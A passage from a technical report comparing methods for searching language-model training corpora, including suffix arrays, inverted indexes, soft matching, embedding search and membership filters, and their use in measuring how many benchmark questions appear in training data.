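This probably explains some much faster results from the University of Graz. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) used the infini-gram mini engine to index 1.36 billion news articles, or about 1.19 trillion tokens. They report a median search time of 6.5 milliseconds across 117 shards. But they ran each of their 50 test queries ten times, so after the first run most of the data was probably already in memory. A first search for a rare phrase should take longer.

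### The price of indexing all of Common Crawl

Xu and colleagues estimate that an index of all of Common Crawl would need 1,500 shards and 1,200 days of work on one machine. A shard can hold up to 700 GB of text, so a petabyte needs at least 1,430 of them. At 19 hours each, 1,500 shards would take just under 1,190 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. The finished index would take up 0.44 PB.

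The estimate is consistent with existing indexes, which took about 1.2 days per terabyte to build. Elazar and colleagues rented a machine for WIMBD at about $9.40 an hour. At that price, building the whole index would cost about $270,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because each machine needs over twice as much memory as that one.

The Allen School estimates that storing an index of the whole internet with earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month. If that estimate assumes 6 PB of storage, then at the same price per terabyte, a token index like infini-gram's would cost about $150,000 a month and the FM-index about $37,000. Even $37,000 a month is a lot for a university group that offers a free service.

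Searching the full index could also be slow. The number of steps doesn't depend on how much text a shard contains, but the program has to repeat those steps in every shard. With 1,500 shards, it would need 60 times as many disk reads as for DCLM-baseline. If one machine did all of them and the time grew in proportion, a 10-byte query would take 24 seconds and a 1,000-byte query 25 minutes. Spreading the shards over many machines would solve this, but someone would have to pay for them as long as the service runs.

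Much of the petabyte is duplicate text because Common Crawl fetches many pages repeatedly. Removing the duplicates before indexing would make the index considerably smaller, but it would also discard information about how many copies of a text were available to developers who keep duplicates from different crawls, as FineWeb's developers do.

Nobody appears to have published an index of Common Crawl's entire main archive. Xu and colleagues planned to keep adding new crawls, but in 2026 the latest one on the infini-gram mini list is from July 2025. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since one machine can index a monthly crawl in about 12 days. Lazzaroni and colleagues indexed all of Common Crawl's separate news archive from August 2016 to April 2026.

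These services depend on research institutions and grants. The US National Science Foundation funded part of the work on infini-gram mini, and the University of Graz hosts Infini-News. To guard against changes to the corpus during a study, Infini-News returns the index version with every search and does not continue that search on a later version.

Researchers can download infini-gram mini's indexes, as they can infini-gram's. The infini-gram mini index for The Pile is 588 GB, small enough for a laptop with a large disk. The transfer would cost about $53 at the rate Amazon charges for downloading infini-gram's files.

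## Can a search find text that is worded differently?

Infini-gram and infini-gram mini find only exact matches of a phrase. A search for "the ferry leaves at nine" misses "Ferries leave at nine" and "The boat departs at nine". An inverted index can ignore differences in capitalization, accents and word endings. Soft matching also accepts other words with similar meanings, as long as they come in the same order. Embedding search looks for passages with a similar meaning, whatever their wording. Looser matching makes it harder to say how often something occurs in the corpus.

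### Inverted indexes

An inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index of a book. A program called an analyzer first splits the text into words and normalizes them. It usually converts capitals to lowercase. It may also drop very common words, such as "the" and "at", and reduce the others to stems, so that "ferry" and "ferries" both become "ferri". Suppose a corpus consists of three documents:

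- A: "The ferry leaves at nine."
- B: "Ferries leave the island at noon."
- C: "The boat departs at nine."

The index then has seven entries:

| Stem | Documents |
|---|---|
| ferri | A, B |
| leav | A, B |
| nine | A, C |
| island | B |
| noon | B |
| boat | C |
| depart | C |

The program analyzes a query in the same way and looks up its words. A Boolean query combines the lists, so "ferry AND nine" returns only A, while "ferry OR boat" returns all three documents. The words can be any distance apart, whereas infini-gram's public service requires them to be within 1,000 tokens of each other. A fuzzy query also matches words that differ by a letter or two, which helps with misspellings. If the index stores the position of every word, the program can also answer phrase queries. "Ferry leaves" matches both A and B, because "Ferries leave" has the same two stems next to each other.

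Many searches return more documents than anyone wants to read, so search engines rank them. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each query word *t* that a document contains:

IDF(*t*) · *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* · *L*/*M*)).

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length and *M* is the average document length. The constants *k* and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75. For a word that occurs in *n* of the corpus's *N* documents, IDF(*t*) is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)). Rare words therefore count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents score somewhat lower.

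The analyzer reduces the query "ferry to the island" to "ferri", which has an IDF of ln 1.6 = 0.47, and "island", which has an IDF of ln 2.67 = 0.98. Document B contains both terms. It has four words after analysis, against an average of 3.33, so the rest of the formula multiplies the sum of the IDFs by 0.924, giving a score of 1.34. Document A contains only "ferri" and scores 0.49. Document C scores zero because it shares no word with the query, although the boat it mentions may well be a ferry.

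BM25 ignores word order, so it gives "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" the same score. Yoneda and colleagues list Elasticsearch as a tool that doesn't respect word order, which is true of BM25 ranking but not of phrase queries. They also point out that search time grows with the frequency of the query's rarest word. A phrase made up entirely of common words is slow to find because each word's list of documents is long.

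### Search engines for training corpora

Dodge and colleagues put an index of C4 online in 2021, an early use of this method on training data. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that the index had no documentation of which version of C4 it covered or how its makers had processed the text. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues' own tool covers ROOTS, the 1.6 TB corpus used to train the open model BLOOM. ROOTS contains text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

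The ROOTS Search Tool divides the 598 million documents in ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, into 2.17 billion snippets of at most 128 words. This makes BM25 scores easier to compare and keeps users from reconstructing whole documents. The tool also hides personal information it detects in results. Users who put a query in quotation marks get an exact search with a suffix array instead of a ranked list. One search found 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, all of them to Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. Someone who saw only the count might have concluded that BLOOM was trained on text about the death of Elizabeth II in 2022.

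Piktus and colleagues built 13 separate indexes for ROOTS, most of them for a single language. Lucene, the search library inside Elasticsearch and several similar tools, has analyzers for languages such as English, French, Arabic and Chinese. Catalan text goes through the Spanish analyzer. For Vietnamese, Basque, and the Indian and Niger-Congo languages in ROOTS, their tool splits text at spaces. This works badly for Basque, which adds endings to its nouns, so a search for *etxe* ("house") misses *etxean* ("in the house"). The English index is 1.6 times as large as its text, while the one for Indian languages is about ten times as large (714 GB for 70 GB of text).

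Some of the same researchers then built one engine for searching C4, The Pile, ROOTS and the captions from LAION. In *GAIA Search*, Piktus, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) report 5.8 billion snippets and 5.55 TB of indexes. They acknowledge that splitting text at spaces gives worse results than language models' tokenizers, which cut words into frequent pieces, particularly in languages with little text. Whoever builds such a tool also has to pay for hosting, which gets expensive at several terabytes.

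Words are also a poor unit for program code. *StarCoder* (2023) describes how the code model's developers indexed its training data by overlapping runs of three characters, so that a search can match part of a variable name. WIMBD's search engine, which Elazar and colleagues built with Elasticsearch, accepts Boolean queries from programs and counts the documents that contain a phrase. Infini-gram counts occurrences, so the two tools can give different numbers for the same phrase in the same corpus even if they split the text identically.

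### The Apertus index

In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) describe building a much larger Elasticsearch index. It covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the training data of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. More than half of the indexed text is English web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and most of the rest is web text in other languages. The index has nearly twice as many tokens as any infini-gram index, though infini-gram mini's indexes cover more text.

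The group worked on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 modules, each combining a CPU and a GPU. Four modules make up a node. The group used 7,741 node hours, including trial runs and searches, less than 0.1 percent of the computation used to train Apertus. The work would have taken almost 11 months on a single node. The official Elasticsearch package didn't run on Alps, so the group had to build its own. They also had to turn off one of Elasticsearch's methods for reading files, which made disk access less efficient and increased memory use.

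Storage delays limit how fast the program can add documents. Each new document needs two round trips to the disk, one after the other, and each can take about 50 microseconds, so the program can add at most about 10,000 documents a second, however short they are. It added English pages at this limit, but the main collection of European web pages at only 589 documents a second. Most of the difference is probably because about 68 percent of the documents in the European collection were copies, which the program read and then skipped. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of multilingual text, but the program added a smaller set of European pages, from which they removed no copies, at 1,932 documents a second, and a set in other languages at 5,868.

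The skipped copies also affect the counts. The makers of the European collection deliberately put back up to eight copies of good documents, so Apertus may have trained eight times on a passage that the index contains once.

The reported index sizes add up to about 23 TB. Each index is 1.1 to 2.8 times the size of its data, but the data files were probably compressed. The English index takes up 12.7 TB for 4.8 trillion tokens, or 2.6 bytes per token. The FineWeb-Edu text that Yoneda and colleagues indexed has 4.9 bytes per token. At that rate, the English index would be smaller than the uncompressed text it covers.

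Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used the index to look for offensive language. One of their sources was a list of "bad" words, available in 28 languages, that Google had used to filter C4.

| Language | Terms on the list | Hits in the index (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 403 | 661.6 |
| French | 91 | 202.5 |
| Italian | 168 | 18.5 |
| German | 66 | 14.9 |
| Esperanto | 37 | 3.1 |
| Arabic | 38 | 1.7 |
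| Filipino | 14 | 0.6 |
| Thai | 31 | 0.3 |
| Kabyle | 22 | 0.0001 |

The French total is almost certainly wrong as a measure of French profanity. Three words, *con*, *péter* and *bitte*, account for 189.6 million of the 202.5 million hits. All three are vulgar in French, but *con* also means "with" in Spanish and Italian, and *bitte* means "please" in German. The analyzer removes capitals and accents, so *péter* also matches the name Peter. Esperanto, which has more hits than Arabic, probably has the same problem. Normalization helps people find variants of a word, but it also merges unrelated words.

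The English total is less misleading, but "sex", "sexual" and "sexually" make up more than a third of it. A second list, of slurs and discriminatory terms, produced 1.25 billion hits in English. In several languages, its most common terms included words for "dying" or "killing". The researchers conclude that developers can't remove all such words without badly damaging the model. They also searched for text that might help someone make weapons and found relevant terms in several languages besides English, so an English filter alone would miss some of that text.

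The group argues that using such searches to remove dangerous text from the training data can make a model safe in a way that no prompt can undo, because a model can't repeat text it was never trained on. However, this requires finding all the dangerous text, and an inverted index finds only documents that contain the listed words.

### Soft matching

To find "The boat departs at nine" with the query "the ferry leaves at nine", a program has to treat "boat" as similar to "ferry" and "departs" as similar to "leaves". It can measure this similarity with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated words.

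SoftMatcha, a tool from 2025, combined word vectors with an inverted index. It couldn't handle more than 50 billion tokens, and Yoneda and colleagues calculate that one trillion would require 20 TB of memory. Their SoftMatcha 2, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a form of suffix array instead. The English version has vectors for 400,000 words.

The program first needs a score for a whole phrase. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the cosine similarities of the corresponding words, the score is

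1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1 − *c*ᵢ) − 1) + 1),

with β set to 10,000. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the cosines are 0.63 for "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 for "medal" and "medals". The calculation goes as follows:

- For the first pair, 10,000^0.37 − 1 = 29.2.
- For the second pair, 10,000^0.15 − 1 = 2.98.
- The sum plus 1 is 33.2, and its logarithm to base 10,000 is 0.38.
- The score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

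The worst-matching word largely determines the score. "Bronze medal" in the singular would score 0.63, so the extra "s" lowers the score by only 0.01. The first SoftMatcha used the lowest cosine as the score, so it gave both phrases 0.63. If the program instead subtracted every difference in full, "bronze medals" would fall to 0.48, and phrases with several small differences would rank too low.

An added or missing word reduces the score by a factor that depends on how much information the word carries, as estimated from its vector. Leaving out "the" reduces it only slightly. A search for "importance of the machine learning", which occurs 103 times in FineWeb-Edu, also finds "importance of machine learning", which scores 85 percent and occurs 12,662 times.

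Here are some results for "olympics gold medalist" in the same corpus:

| Phrase | Similarity | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |

An exact search would have found fewer than 1 percent of the mentions in this table. But the table ranks "silver medalist", which refers to a different person, above "gold medallist", the British spelling. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often occur in the same contexts. In a German corpus, a search for "I love books, but" also returned "I hate books". A user can trust the count for each phrase but has to decide which phrases to add together.

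### How soft matching stays fast

If every word had ten acceptable versions, a five-word query would expand to 100,000 phrases and a ten-word query to 10 billion. Looking up each one would take far too long. But most of these phrases never occur in any text, and SoftMatcha 2 discards them early.

For "olympics gold medal", the program starts with words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then follows each of them with words similar to "gold" and keeps the two-word phrases that occur. It adds a third word only to those phrases. If "paralympics golden" doesn't occur in the corpus, the program doesn't have to look for "paralympics golden medal" or any other phrase that starts with those two words.

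Two shortcuts reduce the work further. The program keeps tables of existing two- and three-word combinations of common words in memory, so it can rule out many candidates without reading from the disk. When a partial phrase occurs at most 50 times, the program reads what follows each occurrence instead of guessing. With all these methods, the number of lookups grew by a factor of 2.3 for each additional token, compared with 5.2 without them. Over nine additional tokens, that compounds to a factor of about 1,800 instead of more than 2.6 million.

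Each lookup also has to be fast. A search in an ordinary suffix array takes about 40 steps for a corpus of this size, and most of them require disk access. SoftMatcha 2 stores a sorted list of all 12-token sequences in the corpus, divided into small blocks, and keeps the first sequence of each block in memory. Like a list of the first word on every page of a dictionary, these sequences show which block to check for a phrase, so the search needs only one disk access to read it.

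The sorted list for FineWeb-Edu would take up 40 TB, but it contains so many repeated sequences that compression reduces it to 5.6 TB. The files for displaying examples bring the total to 21.6 TB. They could go on cheaper, slower disks because each query needs only a few of them.

Yoneda and colleagues tested the program with 400 queries written by Google's Gemini, each up to ten tokens long. They asked for the 20 most similar phrases with a score of at least 0.45. On 1.4 trillion tokens, half of the searches finished within 90 milliseconds and 95 percent within 278. When they broadened the search to 80 phrases and a minimum score of 0.2, 95 percent finished within 5.7 seconds.

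The method compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It also can't match sentences whose parts are in a different order, so a search for "The ferry leaves at nine" won't find "At nine, the ferry leaves". Queries can have at most 12 tokens, which is enough for a phrase but not a paragraph. The method works less well with the tokenizers of language models, which split rarer words into pieces. Llama 2's tokenizer cuts "chocolate" into "ch", "oc" and "olate", and the program looks for similar pieces instead of similar words.

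In the test with 400 queries, exact search found nothing for 5.8 percent of the queries, and soft search found nothing for 2.3 percent. The difference is small partly because most of the queries were short. A harder test used sentences of 20 to 50 words from 10,000 web documents. GPT-5.4 rewrote 400 of the sentences in different words, and each program had to identify the document that the original sentence came from.

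| Method | Correct document ranked first |
|---|---|
| Exact matches of four-word phrases | 65.5% |
| SoftMatcha | 74.5% |
| BM25 | 82.8% |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 84.3% |
| SoftMatcha 2 with more weight on rare phrases | 85.8% |

BM25, a decades-old method that does not match synonyms, did almost as well as SoftMatcha 2. A rewritten sentence usually keeps its names, numbers and technical terms, and these are often enough to identify a document. All of these percentages would probably be lower on a pretraining corpus, which has many thousands of times more documents that could be confused with the right one. An inverted index is still a sensible first choice for finding the source of a paraphrase. Soft matching is more useful for finding and counting variants of a particular phrase.

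### Embedding search

Embedding search might match "The crossing has been cancelled because of high winds" with "No boats today, it's too stormy", which BM25 and SoftMatcha 2 are unlikely to do. It computes an embedding, usually a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, for the query and for each passage of the corpus. It then returns the query's nearest neighbors, the passages whose embeddings are most similar to its own.

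A neural network has to process the entire corpus first. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) needed about two days on eight H100 graphics processors to embed 260 GB of text with an 8-billion-parameter network. That text was 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data plus all the data from its later training. On the same hardware at the same speed, FineWeb-Edu's 6.7 TB would take about 52 days, and the petabyte of text in Common Crawl would take 21 years. A smaller network would be faster but might represent the text less well.

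The embeddings also take up a lot of space. CompactDS, a collection that language models can draw information from, has 380 billion words from web pages, books, papers and forums. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) divided it into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words each. With 768 numbers per passage and four bytes per number, the embeddings take up about 5.8 TB (the paper gives 5.4). Comparing a query with all of them would be slow, and few computers have enough memory to hold them.

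CompactDS therefore groups similar embeddings into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters closest to the query. It also compresses the embeddings by replacing each part of an embedding with the closest entry in a small table. The index then fits in 456 GB of memory, and a search takes less than a second. But the search is only approximate, because it can miss the best passage if that passage is in a cluster it skips or if compression makes the passage look less similar to the query than it is.

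To make up for some of this loss, CompactDS retrieves 100 to 1,000 candidates and reranks them using uncompressed embeddings stored on disk. Reranking can't recover a passage that the first search missed. Lyu and colleagues tested the collection by letting a model consult it during an exam. The first search alone raised the model's score by 26 percent, and reranking increased the gain to 33 percent. Reranking also used a stronger embedding network, so these results don't show how much compression alone had lowered the score.

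Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych found in 2021 that embedding search loses accuracy faster than word matching as an index grows, especially if the embeddings are short. A larger index has more passages that happen to lie close to a query without answering it. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a search system for 200 million web pages, cites their result as a reason to look for alternatives. Some systems use an inverted index alongside the embeddings, which *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) calls hybrid indexing.

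CompactDS covers less than a tenth as much text as Dolma 3's training mix. An older collection, MassiveDS, needs more than 12 TB of memory to answer without delays of several minutes. Both were made to help models answer questions, which affects their use in auditing. To keep CompactDS small, Lyu and colleagues reduced its web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion, mainly by removing pages of low educational value. They also removed paragraphs that resembled questions from their tests. CompactDS therefore lacks most of the spam, abuse and leaked exam questions that an auditor might look for.

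Even a perfect embedding search couldn't measure how often something occurs, because every passage has some similarity to every query and there is no natural cutoff for a match. The number of matches depends on how many passages the user requests or what minimum similarity the user sets, and both choices are arbitrary. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for programming problems that matched test questions and had a language model judge the most similar pairs, because similarity alone couldn't establish that two problems were equivalent. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85 percent were equivalent. This kind of search can find good examples, and a judge can confirm them, but the total is only a minimum for how often something occurs.

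### Checking membership and looking up training steps

Two other tools don't tolerate differences in wording but have other advantages. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) only checks whether a passage is in the corpus. It uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each piece of text in the corpus, several hash functions select positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To check a piece of text, the program looks at the bits in the positions that the same hash functions select for it. If any of them is 0, the text was never added. If all are 1, the text is probably in the corpus, but other pieces of text may have set the same bits by chance.

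The filter for The Pile takes up 27 GB, about 3 percent of the size of the data, and gives a false positive for about one in 1,000 pieces of text. To save space, it stores only consecutive 50-character pieces of each document (characters 1 to 50, 51 to 100, and so on). The program then checks every run of 50 characters in a query. A copied passage of 99 characters or more always contains a complete stored piece, but a shorter one may not, because it can fall across a boundary between pieces. A query of 1,000 characters involves 951 checks, so it should produce about one false match. Matches exactly 50 characters apart are much stronger evidence of copying, because several false matches would rarely line up this way.

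Short passages cause another problem. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) used such a filter to check whether code models had seen certain bugs and their fixes. These snippets were often shorter than the filter's 50-token pieces, so they needed surrounding code to reach that length. If the padding comes only from the code before a snippet, a match may lie entirely in the padding. The filter also can't show where a match occurs or how many copies there are. The makers of StarCoder, whose filter is 26 GB, offer it as a quick first check and refer users to the Elasticsearch index for details.

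A Bloom filter contains no readable text. Marone and Van Durme suggest that even the developer of a closed model could publish one, which would let outsiders check for individual documents. The legal risk to the developer would be much the same as with a searchable index.

*TokenSmith* (Khan, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is for people who have the training data and want to see which text a model was trained on at a particular point. It is designed for tokenized files in the format of Megatron, a widely used training program. If a model's error suddenly jumps at step 40,000, the user can enter that step number and see the batch of text from that step. The OLMo 2 team investigated such jumps in their own training runs and found sequences with many repeated n-grams in the batches responsible.

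TokenSmith can also search for exact sequences of tokens and edit the training data in place, for instance by inserting a sentence for an experiment. Without TokenSmith, a researcher might have to tokenize the whole corpus again, which can take more than a day for 500 billion tokens. In a corpus of a million documents, 100 insertions took less than half a second. Large pretraining corpora have billions of documents, but Khan and colleagues found that the time hardly depended on the size of the corpus.

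### The methods compared

The costs in this table are for different corpora and only give a rough idea of the resources each method needs.

| Method | Word order | What may differ from the query | Finds every match? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | Kept | Nothing | Yes | 9.9 TB of disk for 1.4 trillion tokens |
| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | Kept | Nothing | Yes | 0.44 times the size of the text, but slow for long queries |
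| Inverted index, phrase query | Kept | Capitals, accents and word endings, depending on the analyzer; a set number of extra words | Yes, counted by document | About 23 TB for 8.6 trillion tokens |
| Inverted index, BM25 ranking | Ignored | The same, plus missing words and any amount of other text | Ranks documents that share a word with the query | The same index |
| Soft matching (SoftMatcha 2) | Kept | Similar, added or missing words | Yes, for each phrase it returns | 21.6 TB for 1.4 trillion tokens, and a server with 1 TB of memory |
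| Embedding search (CompactDS) | Has little influence | Any wording | No | 456 GB of memory for 380 billion words, disk space for full embeddings, and graphics processors to compute them |
| Membership filter (Data Portraits) | Kept within each piece of 50 characters | Spacing | Only reports presence; can miss passages under 99 characters and gives some false positives | 27 GB for The Pile |
| TokenSmith | Kept | Nothing | Yes, and can display the text of any training step | The tokenized training files and a search index |

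## Are test questions in the training data, and which searches find them?

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If the training data contains those questions or close equivalents, a good score may partly reflect what the model has already seen. Researchers call this overlap benchmark contamination. Looking for it is also the best available way to compare search methods, because every search starts from known texts. Searches have found anywhere from almost none to all of a test's questions, depending largely on what counts as a match.

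### Whole questions in one document

In 2023, as part of WIMBD, Elazar and colleagues made one of the first large comparisons, searching The Pile, C4, RedPajama and OSCAR for 82 test sets. They used only tests whose questions have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences, and counted a question as contaminated if one document contained all the parts word for word. Two sentences from the same question rarely appear on a web page by chance, though a single sentence easily can. They ignored the answers because copies of a test record them in different ways ("entailment" in one, "0" in another).

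The table gives the share of contaminated questions for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a related test, and three tests from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections that were standard at the time.

| Test | Task | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 29% | 30% | 32% | 58% |
| RTE | Decide whether one text follows from another | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 67% |
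| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 100% |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 64% | 49% | 19% | 60% |
| Winogrande | Same as Winograd, with many more questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RedPajama contains every COPA question and the other corpora contain hardly any, so RedPajama probably includes a copy of the whole test. A corpus can contain both sentences of a WiC question without containing a copy of the test, because WiC's makers took sentences from dictionaries such as WordNet and Wiktionary, and both sentences can be on the same dictionary page. Such a page may still give away the answer, because dictionaries sort their examples by meaning.

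Only 15 of the 82 test sets reached 5 percent in any corpus, and that number counts RTE twice, once for each collection. Many of the other 67 have rates of 1 or 2 percent, so Elazar and colleagues overstate the result when they write that these sets do not appear in the corpora. They call their rates an upper bound for exact copies, because the parts of a question can be far apart in a long document. The rates exclude reworded copies.

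### Pieces of 50 characters

If a copy differs from the original by one word, a search for the whole question fails. Xu and colleagues therefore used infini-gram mini to search for pieces of each question. They cut the question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

score = pieces that occur in the corpus / all pieces.

They called a question clean if its score was below 20 percent, dirty if it was at least 80 percent, and suspicious if it was in between.

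One question in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, is "A pyramid has 6 vertices and 6 faces. How many edges does it have?" It has 66 characters, so only its first five words can start a 50-character piece. The scores below assume that the corpus contains one similar text and nothing else that matches.

| Text in the corpus | Pieces found | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question | 5 of 5 | 100% | Dirty |
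| "The pyramid" instead of "A pyramid" | 4 of 5 | 80% | Dirty |
| "A solid" instead of "A pyramid" | 3 of 5 | 60% | Suspicious |
| "8 faces" instead of "6 faces" | 0 of 5 | 0% | Clean |

All five pieces include the middle of the question, so changing one digit there reduces the score to zero. In a question of a hundred words, the same change would stop only about nine pieces from matching, and the question would still count as dirty. The method therefore requires a much closer match for short questions than for long ones.

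Xu and colleagues checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks. These are some of the shares they found to be dirty:

| Benchmark | Content | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
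| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics contest | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | 0% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

They describe the contamination of 12 benchmarks as non-trivial. They don't give a threshold for "non-trivial", but in exactly 12 benchmarks, at least 3 percent of questions are dirty in The Pile, DCLM-baseline or the January crawl. A benchmark without dirty questions can still have many suspicious ones. In DCLM-baseline, 341 of the 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, are suspicious.

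The highest figure, 40 percent for SQuAD, is the least worrying. SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question, so the figure mainly shows that DCLM-baseline contains a lot of Wikipedia text. Searching for passages may also explain why the rate went from 2.7 to 33 percent between two monthly crawls. Many SQuAD passages come from the same few articles, and the crawler may have fetched those articles in only one of the months.

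For the other benchmarks, it matters whether the answer appears next to the question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read about 850 characters of text around a match for each dirty question. It found the correct answer, in the benchmark's own form or in other words, for 77 percent of dirty questions in The Pile, 85 percent in DCLM-baseline and 64 percent in the January crawl. Between 1 and 3 percent were chance matches. The model would have missed an answer key at the bottom of a long page. On the other hand, the reading tests SQuAD and CoQA supply 28 percent of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline, and their answers are usually in the passage.

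Copies of test questions get online in several ways. Contest organizers or fans publish the problems, bloggers and researchers quote a question as an example, and quiz sites have the same questions that a benchmark's makers collected. Most of the GSM8K matches come from a Hugging Face dataset that pairs the original questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models notice errors. Training on that dataset would expose a model to the questions but not the right answers.

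None of the 2024 contest problems could have been in DCLM-baseline, whose crawls end in 2022. Xu and colleagues set up a public bulletin of contamination rates to keep track of newer tests, and anyone can submit a benchmark for checking. Their newest index is of the July 2025 crawl, so the bulletin probably can't show whether questions published after that have spread online.

### Similar words in the same order

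Yoneda and colleagues repeated this kind of test with SoftMatcha 2, which also accepts similar, added or missing words. They searched all of FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They used ten-token pieces and counted a piece as found if the corpus had a phrase with a similarity of at least 0.6. As before, they classified a question as dirty at a score of 80 percent.

Exact matching flagged 338 questions, or 13.2 percent, and soft matching flagged 36 more. Yoneda and colleagues read these 36 and confirmed 29. Of those, 18 were slightly reworded versions of the test question, and 11 were "template leakage", meaning the same question with different numbers or details. One of the 11 is the pyramid question. Its match in FineWeb-Edu is a question about a polyhedron with 6 vertices and 8 faces, which an exact search for 50-character pieces would have missed.

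Some of the 18 reworded questions differ from the original by little more than a comma, so a search that ignored punctuation would also have found them. Yoneda and colleagues didn't check the 338 exact matches by hand. They also didn't search in any other way for copies of the 2,190 questions that neither method flagged, so the study measures how much soft matching adds to exact matching but not how much both miss.

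### The same problem in different words

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates, which are training items equivalent to a test question but worded differently. They count an item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For the search, they used their embeddings of 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, which developers use to turn the model into an assistant.

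One study searched five datasets for duplicates of 257 beginner-level programming tasks from MBPP and 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. For each problem, it took 100 close matches from each dataset. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, reviewed the pairs that Flash accepted. Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems.

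These two figures combine pretraining and post-training data. All five datasets contained duplicates of MBPP tasks, and the pretraining sample was one of the main sources of CodeForces duplicates. The group found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries for testing reasoning. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test in the data for reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training. An ordinary exact search would have found those copies. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

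Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against their own labels for 190 pairs. It accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs they had labeled the same or equivalent. When the test question was only a special case or a part of the training item, the judge missed 30.4 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates in any category.

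They conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but this isn't certain for CodeForces, where one false match among hundreds of candidates is enough to count a problem as duplicated. They confirmed 1,150 CodeForces pairs, or about one in 200 if they judged all 234,000 candidates. At that rate, even a half-percent error rate would matter, and the validation set is too small to rule one out, with only 23 unrelated and 23 loosely related pairs for CodeForces. The second judge probably removed many errors, but the paper gives no error rate for it. The search also missed real duplicates, including nearly all of those in the other 99 percent of the pretraining data, so the true share could be higher or lower than 76 percent.

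The MBPP result is much more certain. About 40 percent of the pairs the group sampled from the closest 0.1 percent of matches were duplicates, far too many to be mistakes in judging.

The group also sorted 2,350 confirmed pairs by how the training item differs from the test question:

| Relation to the test question | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
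| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem (for example, keep the even numbers instead of removing the odd ones) | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

For example, one MBPP task is to write a Python function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and the pretraining sample contains a function in another language with the same formula. The judge labeled the two equivalent, even though the second function would return a wrong result in most languages with that syntax, because 4/3 is rounded down to 1.

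### Do equivalent problems raise scores?

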